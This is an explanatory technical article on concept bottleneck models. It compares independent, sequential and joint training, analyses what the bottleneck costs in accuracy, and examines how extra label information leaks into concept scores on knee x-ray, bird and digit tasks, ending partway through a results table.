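# Concept Bottleneck Models: Independent, Sequential and Joint Training, and What the Bottleneck Costs in Accuracy

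## What a concept bottleneck model is and the three ways to train one

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of concepts, which are properties that people have named in advance, such as "bone spur present" for a knee x-ray or "black wings" for a photograph of a bird. It then computes its answer from those estimates alone, which is why the narrow layer that holds them is called the bottleneck. Most image classifiers instead go from pixels to answer through thousands of internal numbers without agreed meanings, so a user who doubts the answer has little to inspect.

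Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design and gave it its usual form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They imagine a radiologist working with a model that grades the severity of knee osteoarthritis. She may want to know whether a high grade came from a narrow gap between the bones, or what the grade would be without an apparent bone spur that she recognises as an artefact of the x-ray. With a concept bottleneck model, she can read the predicted concepts off the middle layer, and she can overwrite one of them and recompute the grade. Overwriting a concept is called an intervention. An intervention can require less expertise than the task itself, since many people who cannot name a bird's species can see what colour its wings are.

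This is also why the models interest people who work on human oversight of AI. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) add in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that, for oversight to be meaningful, correcting a concept should have a predictable and beneficial effect on the final prediction.

Researchers used the idea before it had this name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) trained 65 classifiers for describable traits such as gender, age and hair colour, then gave the trait scores of two photographs to a final classifier that decided whether they showed the same person. In *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes, so that a system could recognise an animal from its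 description without any training images of it. Deep networks trained end to end, straight from input to label, came into wide use later and soon became more accurate than both systems, and the impression spread that working through human concepts reduces accuracy. Koh and colleagues tested that impression by comparing modern networks with and without a concept bottleneck.

### The model in symbols

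Each training example has three parts: an input x, a list c of k concept values, and a label y. The concept predictor g maps the input to k numbers, ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. The label predictor f maps those k numbers to a predicted label, so the whole model is

ŷ = f(g(x)).

Task accuracy measures how often ŷ is right, and concept accuracy measures how often ĉ is right. To turn an existing network into a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add a training penalty that ties each unit to one concept. The training data must therefore include concept labels, which are the main expense, but new inputs don't need them because g predicts the concepts. Human annotators are no longer the only source of these labels. Verghese and colleagues also list methods that extract concepts from a trained network's internal representations, and methods that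 use large general-purpose models to discover them.

Several related designs use concepts without a bottleneck. A multi-task network predicts both the concepts and the label from shared layers, so overwriting a concept doesn't change the label. A network with a side channel passes the concepts to f but also lets other information from the input bypass them. Overwriting a concept changes this network's output, but the side channel may still carry information about the old value. Researchers can also fit a probe to a trained network. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal values. Even with a good probe, it is unclear how to change that one concept without changing anything else.

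### Three objectives and a control

Training needs a measure of error for the label, L_Y, and one for each concept, L_C. For graded quantities such as the severity of arthritis, the error is usually the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. For yes-or-no concepts, g produces a logit, which can be any real number, and the sigmoid function σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −2 gives about 0.12. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. If g outputs a logit of 2 for "red wing", the loss is about 0.13 when the wing is red and about 2.13 when it is not. Confident mistakes produce much larger losses than hesitant ones. For a label with 200 possible species, the same formula applies to the probability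 of the true species.

Koh and colleagues compare three ways of putting these losses together. In the formulas below, i runs over training examples and j over concepts.

Independent training solves two unconnected problems:

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

In independent training, the label predictor f learns from the annotated concepts and receives predictions from the concept predictor g only at test time. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes its version this way, with f given true concept values in training and estimated probabilities afterwards. A label predictor fitted to zeros and ones then has to handle values like 0.7 and 0.35, some of them on the wrong side of 0.5. If g predicts beak shape poorly, f has had no chance to learn to give beak shape less weight.

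Sequential training obtains g in exactly the same way and then freezes it. Only the second problem changes:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(ĝ(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

In sequential training, f learns from the concept values that the frozen ĝ produces, so it can discount the ones that tend to be wrong. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, credit this scheme with removing the mismatch between training and testing. f does receive predicted concepts in both stages, but some mismatch can remain because a concept predictor is usually more accurate on the images it was trained on than on new ones.

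Joint training fits both halves at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ]

Under joint training, errors on the label also affect the concept predictor g. Networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and the gradient of the label term now passes back through f into g. The predicted concept values can therefore move away from the annotations where that helps to predict the label.

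The control is the standard model, which drops the concept term and minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ). In the main comparison it has the same layers as the other models, including the narrow layer of k units, but those units are not required to represent concepts. Koh and colleagues also trained a version without the narrow layer to check whether its width alone was hurting the control's performance.

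| Scheme | What f receives in training | What f receives at test time | Does label error change g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Annotated concepts | Predicted concepts | No |
| Sequential | Predicted concepts, g frozen | Predicted concepts | No |
| Joint | Predicted concepts, g still changing | Predicted concepts | Yes |
| Standard | Unlabelled internal values | Unlabelled internal values | Yes, and nothing else does |

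### What λ does

In the joint objective, λ sets how heavily concept errors are penalized relative to label errors. At λ = 0, the concept term disappears, leaving the standard model's objective. When λ is small but positive, g's predictions can still differ greatly from the concept annotations if this slightly improves label prediction.

When λ is very large, almost any change to g that worsens its concept predictions raises the joint loss by more than better label predictions could lower it. So g settles where the concept loss is lowest, as it would if trained separately, and f is fitted to the outputs of that g, as in sequential training. This match holds only in the limit, and even then it is slightly loose. If several versions of g reach the same lowest concept loss, joint training selects among them by label loss, while sequential training ignores the label. No value of λ produces independent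 training, because the joint objective never trains f on the annotated concepts.

Koh and colleagues searched over values of λ and kept the model with the best task accuracy among those with high concept accuracy on held-out validation data. This gave λ = 1 for the knee x-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds. Because the concept term is a sum over all k concepts, its total weight is 10 for the ten x-ray concepts and 1.12 for the 112 bird concepts, a ninefold difference rather than a hundredfold one. The two tasks also use different loss functions. Comparing λ across papers therefore requires knowing the number of concepts and the form of the loss.

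### Soft and hard concepts

The designer also chooses whether f receives soft or hard concepts. Soft concepts are real-valued scores, either logits or probabilities, and hard concepts are zeros and ones. In the classification task, Koh and colleagues connected f directly to the logits for sequential and joint training. They also tried a joint variant in which f receives probabilities.

There is more than one way to make concepts hard. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, round each probability to 1 if it is at least 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the probabilities as odds and average the label prediction over all the lists of zeros and ones that might be true, each weighted by its probability:

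p(y | x) = E[ p(y | c) ], with c drawn from p(c | x).

With 112 yes-or-no concepts there are 2¹¹² such lists, so in practice researchers average over a few drawn at random. Shin and colleagues draw five.

Rounding discards uncertainty, since concept scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1. Averaging over draws keeps it, because a concept scored at 0.51 is drawn as 0 about half the time, but each prediction by f still uses a definite list of 0s and 1s. A soft model passes the score itself to f. That score can carry information beyond the named concept, and f's use of that information is called leakage.

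Independent training can produce either a hard or a soft model. The terms "independent" and "hard" are easy to confuse because Havasi and colleagues build their hard models by training the two halves independently, but they also list independent training among the ways to train a soft model. Chauhan and colleagues' independent model, for example, learns f from binary annotations and then receives soft probabilities at test time.

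### How an intervention works

To intervene, a person picks a set S of concepts and supplies their true values. Nothing is retrained and g does not run again, so the model keeps its own predictions for every concept outside S, even those that the correction makes implausible. Then f runs again on the supplied and predicted values together. Havasi and colleagues give an example in which an animal classifier predicts 0.9 for "carnivore", 0.9 for "two-legged" and 0.8 for "claws", and assigns a probability of 0.9 to Tyrannosaurus rex. When the user sets "two-legged" to 0, the prediction changes to cat.

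An intervention edits a value inside the model and implies nothing about cause and effect in the world. In an example from Koh and colleagues, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Reducing the swelling would not cure the patient, but correcting the model's mistaken value for swelling can still improve its arthritis grade, because swelling is evidence of the disease. The edit makes sense only to the extent that the edited unit tracks the concept it is named for, so Koh and colleagues treat high concept accuracy as a precondition.

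If f takes probabilities, or graded values on the same scale as the annotations, correcting a concept just means replacing its predicted value with the true one. This doesn't work if f takes logits, because probabilities of 1 and 0 correspond to logits of plus and minus infinity. Koh and colleagues instead use a rule of thumb based on the logits that g produces for the concept across the training data. They set the corrected logit to the 95th percentile of those values if the concept is present and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. The corrected value is then extreme for that concept but still within the range f was trained on.

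They themselves call the percentile rule ad hoc, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) objects to it on principle. The paper argues that an intervention needs the distribution of logits given that the concept is present, which depends on the overall distribution of logits. That overall distribution often has two clusters, one for images with the concept and one for images without it, and an approximation that only inverts the sigmoid ignores them. This matters when comparing training schemes, because if a sequential or joint model responds badly to interventions, the percentile rule may be partly responsible, along with the training.

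### The knee and bird datasets

Two datasets recur throughout this literature. They differ in ways that affect what a result on either can show.

The Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) is a long-running American study of knee osteoarthritis. It recruited 4,796 people aged 45 to 79 and brought them back for repeated clinic visits with imaging, according to *Osteoarthritis Initiative*, an overview from NIAMS, the US institute that helps fund the study. After removing incomplete records, Koh and colleagues had 36,369 observations from 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. They split the data by patient, so no one's knees appear in both the training and test sets.

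The label is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard score from 0 to 4. A study of the same cohort, *The effect of interactions between BMI and sustained depressive symptoms*, defines grade 2 as definite bone spurs and possibly a narrowed joint space, and grade 4 as large spurs, marked narrowing, severe hardening of the bone and definite deformity. The concepts are ratings of much the same features, and radiologists use them to arrive at the grade. The label is therefore close to a summary of the concepts, which makes this task unusually well suited to a bottleneck.

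Radiologists had rated 18 features besides the grade, and Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training data. The remaining ten concepts are bone spurs and bone hardening on the thigh bone and on the shin bone, plus joint space narrowing, each rated separately for the inner and outer side of the knee. They are ordinal, recording degree as well as presence, and the model predicts them by regression with squared error, without logits. For participants who never reached grade 2 in either knee, radiologists had assessed only joint space narrowing, so Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros for the other concepts. With these zeros, the concepts could not separate most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so Koh and colleagues merged the two grades, leaving a four-level scale from 0 to 3. Two readers judged the grade and the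 joint space, with a procedure for settling certain disagreements, but a single reader judged every other concept, so the "true" concept value in this dataset is often one radiologist's opinion.

The bird dataset is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues collected its 11,788 photographs of 200 species from Flickr and described them in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They paid online workers to mark 312 yes-or-no attributes on each photograph. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The workers were not bird experts, and one might tick "red" where another ticked "rufous".

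Koh and colleagues cleaned up the bird attribute labels by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112. The resulting labels are class-level, so all photographs of a species share the same concept values, whatever the particular bird looks like. The OAI labels are instance-level, so two knees of the same grade can have different concept values.

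Interventions on CUB also correct concepts in groups. A person looking at a wing would report its colour rather than say separately whether it is red, black or brown, so one intervention sets every wing-colour concept at once. If the photograph hides the relevant body part, every concept in the group is set to 0. The experiments use the dataset's labels instead of a person's corrections, which simulates an expert who makes no mistakes.

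The percentile rule is poorly suited to rare concepts. An attribute found in only ten of the 200 species is present in about 5% of the training images. If g mostly ranks those images above the rest, the 95th percentile of its logits falls near the boundary between birds with and without the attribute, so correcting the concept to "present" may set its logit to a value that only weakly indicates presence.

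The label predictors also differ. For the knees, f is a small three-layer network. For the birds, it is a single linear layer, which gives each concept a weight for each species and adds up the results. Papers also prepare the data differently. Chauhan and colleagues convert the ten ordinal OAI concepts into 40 binary ones and treat the grade as a category, so their "OAI" figures are for a different task from Koh and colleagues' regression. Caltech warns that CUB's photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large image collection on which Koh and colleagues first trained their bird networks. Those networks may therefore have been trained on some of the test photographs. This could inflate the accuracy of both standard and bottleneck models, so it casts more doubt on the absolute figures than on the gaps between models.

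## What theory predicts about accuracy under each training scheme

A bottleneck reduces the input to k numbers, which should lower accuracy, but concept labels also give the model information that a standard model never receives. Koh and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the labels improve accuracy more than the bottleneck reduces it.

### A linear case in which the bottleneck helps

The analysis compares independent training with a standard model when every relationship is linear. The input X has d normally distributed features, each with variance σ_X². The k concepts and the label follow

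C = XB + ε₁

Y = Cb + ε₂

Here B is a d × k matrix of weights and b is a list of k weights. The noise has variance σ_C² in each concept and σ_Y² in the label. To simplify the algebra, Koh and colleagues assume that the columns of B are perpendicular to each other and that b and each column of B have length one.

The independent model runs two least-squares regressions, one of concepts on inputs and one of labels on true concepts, each with n examples of its own. It then multiplies the two sets of estimated weights. The standard model regresses labels directly on inputs, using n examples. Koh and colleagues compare the two by excess error, meaning mean squared error beyond that of an ideal predictor that knows the true weights. For large n, the excess errors are approximately

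standard: d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n

independent: at most (kσ_Y² + dσ_C²)/n

The standard model has to estimate d weights from labels that contain both kinds of noise. In the bottleneck model, label noise disturbs the estimates of only k weights, though concept noise still acts through all d input features. Dividing one expression by the other gives the bound:

excess error of independent ÷ excess error of standard ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

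With 10 concepts, 1,000 input features, a noisy label (σ_Y² = 1) and less noisy concepts (σ_C² = 0.1), the bound is 0.11/1.1 = 0.10, so the bottleneck removes at least nine tenths of the excess error. Swapping the noise levels raises the bound to 1.001/1.1 = 0.91, which guarantees a reduction of only about 9%. Concept labels help most when people can annotate the concepts more reliably than the label itself.

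The ratio of 0.10 compares only the error above the noise that no model could predict. With σ_X² = 1 and 10,000 examples, the formulas give a mean squared error in the first case of about 1.22 for the standard model and 1.11 for the bottleneck model, and noise accounts for 1.10 of each. With 100,000 examples, the gap between the models shrinks to about 0.01. The bottleneck model's predicted advantage is therefore mainly that it needs less data.

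The bound also never exceeds 1. The assumptions about B require k to be no larger than d. The analysis also assumes that the label depends on the input only through the concepts, so no relevant concept is missing, and the analysis cannot show how a missing one would affect accuracy. It does not cover sequential or joint training.

Hayashi and Sawada (2023), in *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure*, analyse joint training in a linear network and seem at first to reach the opposite conclusion. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. When the number of training examples, n, is large, the expected error is approximately a constant divided by n. For a bottleneck model with d inputs, k concepts and m outputs, the constant is (m + d)k/2, half the number of weights. A standard linear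 network can have a smaller constant because many different settings of its weights produce identical predictions. Concept labels rule out these alternative settings by fixing what each middle unit must compute.

For 1,000 inputs, 10 concepts and one output, the bottleneck's constant is 5,005, while the formula Hayashi and Sawada quote for a standard network with ten middle units gives 500 when the true relationship is not zero. The bottleneck's constant is about ten times larger because its error covers its predictions of the ten concepts as well as the label. The weights from inputs to concepts account for 5,000 of the 5,005. A multi-task network with ten middle units, which must also predict both, has the same constant if the ten concepts are linearly independent. The gap therefore does not contradict Koh and colleagues' result, which concerns the label alone.

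Hayashi and Sawada (2024) prove in a follow-up, *Upper Bound of Bayesian Generalization Error in Partial Concept Bottleneck Model (CBM)*, that the error is lower when only some of the middle units have concept labels. Leaving the other units unlabelled restores some of the freedom that concept supervision removes. Both papers assume that the true relationship can be expressed through the middle layer, so they too leave open how much accuracy is lost when the bottleneck lacks information needed for the prediction.

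### What missing concepts cost

The accuracy lost to the bottleneck is easiest to state using information theory. The entropy H(Y) measures uncertainty about the label and equals the lowest average cross-entropy loss a predictor can reach without seeing any input. For two equally likely labels, it is ln 2, or 0.693. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains once the concepts are known. The mutual information, I(Y;C) = H(Y) − H(Y|C), is how much knowing the concepts reduces uncertainty about the label.

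The input may still hold information about the label that the concepts lack:

I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

A concept set is complete when this quantity is zero. Havasi and colleagues call this condition the Markovian assumption. They base a completeness score on it and add a side channel for cases where it fails.

If f receives only the true concepts, its expected cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Y|C), however large the network or the dataset. A predictor that also receives the input can reach H(Y|X,C). The gap between these two floors is I(Y;X|C), so a strict bottleneck has a higher minimum loss whenever the concepts are incomplete. If the input determines all the concepts, a standard model can reach the lower floor from the input alone.

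Consider a classifier that must separate equal numbers of cats and dogs from just two concepts, "fur" and "tail", which every animal has. The concepts leave the full 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the label, so f can only guess and is right half the time. A standard model can also use the face and get every picture right. Missing information lowers accuracy when it would sometimes change the best guess. If it would just raise the probability of the most likely label from 0.6 to 0.9, including it would improve the loss but leave the answer the same.

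*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) says that concept sets are rarely complete in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. The bird dataset's class-level labels are unusual because they are complete as long as no two species share the same list of concept values. The bird task is therefore a weak test of what happens when concepts are missing, unless researchers remove some on purpose.

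Even with a complete set of concepts, a model can lose accuracy if g predicts each concept separately. Havasi and colleagues give the example of "fur" and "scales", which exclude each other. If g gives each a probability of 0.5, a hard model that samples them independently will predict both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. Neither combination occurred in the label predictor f's training. To fix this, Havasi and colleagues predict the concepts one at a time, giving g its earlier predictions as additional inputs.

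### Independent against sequential training

If the networks have the same form and are all trained to their optimum, label loss on the training data is highest for independent training, followed by sequential, joint and standard, with ties possible. Sequential training chooses the f with the lowest label loss on g's predictions, so an independently trained f cannot beat it there. Joint training can also choose the sequential pair, so its combined loss is never higher. Because the sequential g already has the lowest possible concept loss, any reduction in the combined loss must come from lower label loss. The standard model minimises label loss alone, so no other scheme can achieve a lower one. Koh and colleagues' linear case shows that the order can reverse on new data.

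Independent training should have the lowest accuracy because its label predictor learns from true concepts but receives predicted ones at test time. Koh and colleagues expect this mismatch to hurt the independent model when nobody intervenes, and to favour it when a person replaces every concept with its true value. A small example shows how this happens, and that correcting only some of the concepts can favour either scheme.

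In a simple example, two yes-or-no concepts both always equal the label. The concept predictor g gets the first right 95% of the time and the second 60% of the time, with independent errors. Under independent training, f is trained only on examples in which the two concepts agree. Nothing in those examples favours one concept over the other, so f might weight them equally and break ties at random. If it does, and g's outputs are rounded to 0 or 1, both predictions are right in 57% of cases and they disagree in 41%. The model is right whenever both predictions are right and in half the cases where they disagree, which gives an accuracy of 57% + 20.5% = 77.5%.

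Sequential training fits f on the concepts g predicts, including g's mistakes. As a result, f learns to follow the first concept whenever the two concepts disagree, and the model reaches 95% accuracy.

| Model | No correction | Only first concept corrected | Only second concept corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, rounded concepts | 77.5% | 80% | 97.5% |
| Sequential, rounded concepts | 95% | 100% | 95% |
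| Independent, accurate probabilities | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Correcting the second concept doesn't change the sequential model's accuracy, because f has learned to ignore that concept. The same correction raises the independent model's accuracy from 77.5% to 97.5%, since f weights both concepts equally and now errs only when the first is wrong and the coin flip picks the wrong label. Correcting the first concept instead reverses the ranking. The sequential model reaches 100% accuracy, while the independent model still makes errors because it gives equal weight to a second concept that is wrong 40% of the time.

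The last row of the table assumes that g passes on accurate probabilities instead of rounding them. The first concept then arrives as 0.95 or 0.05 and the second as 0.6 or 0.4. An f that adds the two and compares the total with 1 will follow the first concept, because its score is further from 0.5. If a person sets the second concept to its true value of 0 or 1, that value outweighs even a mistaken 0.05 or 0.95. Much of the accuracy lost under independent training in this example therefore comes from discarding g's uncertainty. Recovering it depends on probabilities that match how often g is right. If g reported 95% confidence in both concepts, f would again have to guess at random whenever the two disagreed.

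### How label information gets into the concept scores

Passing scores instead of zeros and ones also lets other information through. The label loss encourages this under joint training, but it can happen even when g is trained without that loss. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) explains that a concept's probability depends on how far the input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent". Suppose g has learned "long beak" as any beak over three centimetres. It might give 0.8 to a species with a four-centimetre beak and 0.99 to one with a six-centimetre beak. Both birds have the same annotation for this concept, but a sequentially trained f can use the scores to tell them apart.

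In sequential training, such differences are by-products of learning the concepts. Joint training can also create them because they lower the label loss. Havasi and colleagues illustrate this with cats and dogs, and adding numbers to their example shows how small the penalty is.

In the earlier example, the classifier's only concepts are "fur" and "tail". If g gives both concepts 0.99 on every picture, the concept loss is 2 × −ln 0.99, or about 0.020, and the label loss is 0.693. If g instead gives cats 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and dogs 0.97 for fur and 0.99 for tail, the concept loss rises to about 0.041. But f can then subtract the tail score from the fur score and predict "cat" whenever the result is positive, which can remove nearly all of the label loss. Concept accuracy stays at 100% because every score is still far above the 0.5 threshold.

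With λ = 1, joint training raises the concept loss by about 0.02 and lowers the task loss by nearly 0.69. This trade reduces the total loss until λ reaches about 33. At λ = 0.01, which Koh and colleagues chose for the bird dataset, the weighted concept loss would rise by 0.0002.

The exchange is easier to learn when f takes logits as input. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97 differ by only 0.02, but their logits, about 4.6 and 3.5, differ by 1.1. To bring the label loss down to 0.01, a linear f must multiply the gap by about 4 for logits and about 230 for probabilities. Gradient descent usually takes longer to reach such large weights. Many training recipes also add a penalty proportional to the squared weights, which would be about 3,000 times larger for probabilities.

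Raising λ is also a weaker defence against leakage when f takes logits as input. If g becomes more confident and encodes the same information with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9997, the logit gap is still 1.1, but the extra concept loss drops from 0.02 to 0.0002. If f takes probabilities instead, the gap shrinks to 0.0002 and the weight f needs grows to about 23,000. This fits a finding in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) that stronger concept supervision reduces leakage less in models that pass logits.

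The code also makes interventions unreliable. Suppose the model correctly predicts that a dog has fur, with a score of 0.97, and a user who sees the fur sets the score to 1. The fur score now exceeds the tail score of 0.99, so the version of f that takes probabilities as input switches from dog to cat and predicts cat with a probability of about 0.91.

### Formal definitions of leakage

Researchers have proposed several measures of leakage, and they don't all count the same thing. Parisini and colleagues separate two forms. Concept-task leakage is extra information about the label in a predicted concept ĉᵢ, compared with the annotated concept cᵢ:

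CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

Dividing by H(y) puts the score between 0 and 1. Negative differences count as zero because they indicate a poorly learned concept rather than leakage. In the cat and dog example, the score is 1 because the predicted "fur" determines the label, while the annotated "fur" carries no information about it. Averaging over concepts gives a score for the whole model.

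Inter-concept leakage is excess information about another concept. Parisini and colleagues compare how strongly two predicted concepts depend on each other with how strongly the annotated ones do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Their medical example is a tumour's grade, which describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage, which describes how far it has spread. The two are correlated in patients, so the predicted grade can legitimately carry some information about stage. Leakage begins when it carries more than the true grade does.

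Espinosa Zarlenga defines the same idea slightly differently, as I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ) with i ≠ j, meaning that the prediction of one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does. The paper's formula uses i throughout, but the other concept's index should be j, as in the accompanying figure. With a single index the inequality could never hold, because no score can carry more information about a concept than the concept itself does.

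Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts at once. Their measure is what the predicted concepts add about the label for someone who already knows every true concept:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c)

They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then subtracting the second classifier's loss from the first's. Because g computes ĉ from the input, this quantity cannot exceed I(y;x|c), the information about y that the concepts leave out, so it must be zero when the concept set is complete.

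Parisini and colleagues' score can be positive even when the concept set is complete. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two independent concepts is present, and each concept is present half the time. The two concepts determine the label, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero. But a linear f cannot compute this rule from zeros and ones, and gets at most three of the four combinations right. Joint training can make up the difference by having g compute the label and encode it in the scores. Each annotated concept alone carries no information about the label, so any label information in a single score counts as concept-task leakage. Parisini and colleagues list an f that is too simple for the task among the causes of leakage, along with a low λ, missing concepts and scores that can express more than the annotations. By their definition, a hard model trained independently has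 no leakage.

Almudévar and colleagues use the broadest measure, I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), where Zⱼ is the score for concept j. It counts all the information the score contains about the input beyond its own concept, whether or not the label depends on that information. The ordinary concept loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for carrying anything else. Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a third term to the joint objective, which for yes-or-no concepts pulls each logit towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. They also add random noise to the logits. In the cat and dog example, all four logits would move towards 3, which would tend to close the gap that encodes the species and remove the accuracy gained from it.

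This measure also penalizes a model for justified uncertainty. If a model scores a blurred black wing at 0.7 and a sharp one at 0.99, the difference carries information about the photograph, even though both wings are black. Reducing the measure to zero would also remove the differences in confidence that let the independent model in the table reach 95%.

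## Small constructed tasks that show extra information in concept scores

On most datasets, nobody knows how well the true concepts alone would predict the label, so a model's high accuracy could come from its concepts or from leakage. Researchers can resolve this by building a task where the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts is known. If a bottleneck model exceeds that accuracy, its concept scores must contain extra information about the label. Researchers can use such tasks to prove that leakage happens and to show how the information gets through, but not to measure how much leakage a realistic model has, because they choose conditions that make leakage easy to see.

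### One concept at a time on the knee x-rays

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) gave each model only one of the ten concepts in the knee x-ray task. The label predictor f therefore receives a single number, such as the amount of joint space narrowing on one side of the knee. For comparison, they also gave f the radiologist's rating of that concept. They did this for each of the ten concepts and averaged each result over five random starts. The table gives the root mean squared error in predicting the arthritis grade, where lower is better.

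| What f receives | Range over the ten single concepts | Average over the ten | All ten concepts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model's scores | 0.44–0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sequential model's scores | 0.56–0.76 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Independent model's scores | 0.58–0.79 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The joint model's error hardly depends on which concept it has. The tenth concept is among the least useful when f receives its true value, giving an error of 0.80. Yet the joint model trained on that concept has the lowest error of the ten joint models, 0.44, which matches an independent model with all ten concepts. Its single score must therefore work largely as a prediction of the grade, whatever concept it is named after. Margeloiu and colleagues report no concept errors for these models, so the score may not even predict its concept. They used λ = 1,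 as Koh and colleagues did, and acknowledge that the result depends on this choice.

They describe the independent and sequential models as performing about as well as the true concepts. The sequential model does slightly better, with a lower error for nine concepts and an equal error for the tenth. The independent model has a lower error for six concepts, although its f is the same one that receives the true values, so the advantage must come from the predicted ratings. A predicted rating of 1.4 can convey more about severity than a recorded 1, and it may be less noisy than one radiologist's opinion.

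With all ten concepts, the true values give an error of 0.16. Every trained model has a far higher error, so most of the remaining error comes from predicting the concepts from the x-ray, and this column can't reveal leakage.

### Digit parity without fours or fives

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether sequential training also leaks. Their model had to classify handwritten digits from MNIST as odd or even using only two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, so both concepts were 0 for every image. With equal numbers of odd and even digits, a predictor that receives the true concepts can only guess, and is right 50% of the time. The sequential model, in which f receives concept probabilities, reached 69%.

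As with the beak lengths in the previous section, the extra accuracy comes from scores that reflect each image's distance from the learned boundary. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the scores correlate with the images' first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most (−0.72 for "is 4" and −0.67 for "is 5"). An image's position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy, and the two scores give f a rough estimate of that position.

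Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reproduced the effect with points on a plane. The points form four clusters, centred at heights of −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is 1 for the upper two clusters and 0 for the lower two, while the label alternates from bottom to top (0, 1, 0, 1), so knowing the concept doesn't help predict the label. If g uses a point's height as its logit, the cluster centres receive probabilities of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and f can learn which values go with which label. Rounding these to 0, 0, 1 and 1 removes the extra information. In the experiment, accuracy was 86% with the probabilities and 50% after rounding.

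Lockhart and colleagues also repeated the parity task with threes and fours as the missing digits. Accuracy was 67% with probabilities and 51% with rounded concepts. When they put the missing digits back, the figures were 64% and 60%. The concepts allow about 60%, because they determine the parity of two digits in ten and guessing gets half of the other eight right. The gain from using probabilities fell from about 17 percentage points to 5 once the concepts applied to some of the images, so the 69% in the original experiment is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

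Some of the advantage of soft scores can also come from justified uncertainty. In another of their tasks, every point with label 0 comes from a region where the two concept values overlap completely, so uncertainty about the concept is evidence for label 0. Accuracy was nearly 100% with probabilities and 52% after rounding them, but the difference isn't necessarily leakage.

To separate the two effects, Lockhart and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. They rounded each prediction before averaging. This raised accuracy on the overlapping clusters to 95%, while accuracy on the alternating clusters and the parity task stayed at about 50%. When the clusters overlapped only slightly, the method reached 60%, compared with nearly 100% for ordinary soft scores. Comparing soft and hard models directly can therefore overstate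 leakage, and this correction may discard some useful uncertainty.

### Concepts drawn at random

Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts with no intended meaning, unlike "is 4" and "is 5", which are at least related to digits. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, gave each pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, and added up the weighted pixel values. They defined each concept by whether the total fell below a random threshold. They trained g on these concepts and used its scores to predict parity, then compared the result with a predictor trained on the concepts' true zeros and ones. The accuracies are averages over ten runs.

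| Number of random concepts | True zeros and ones | Soft scores | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
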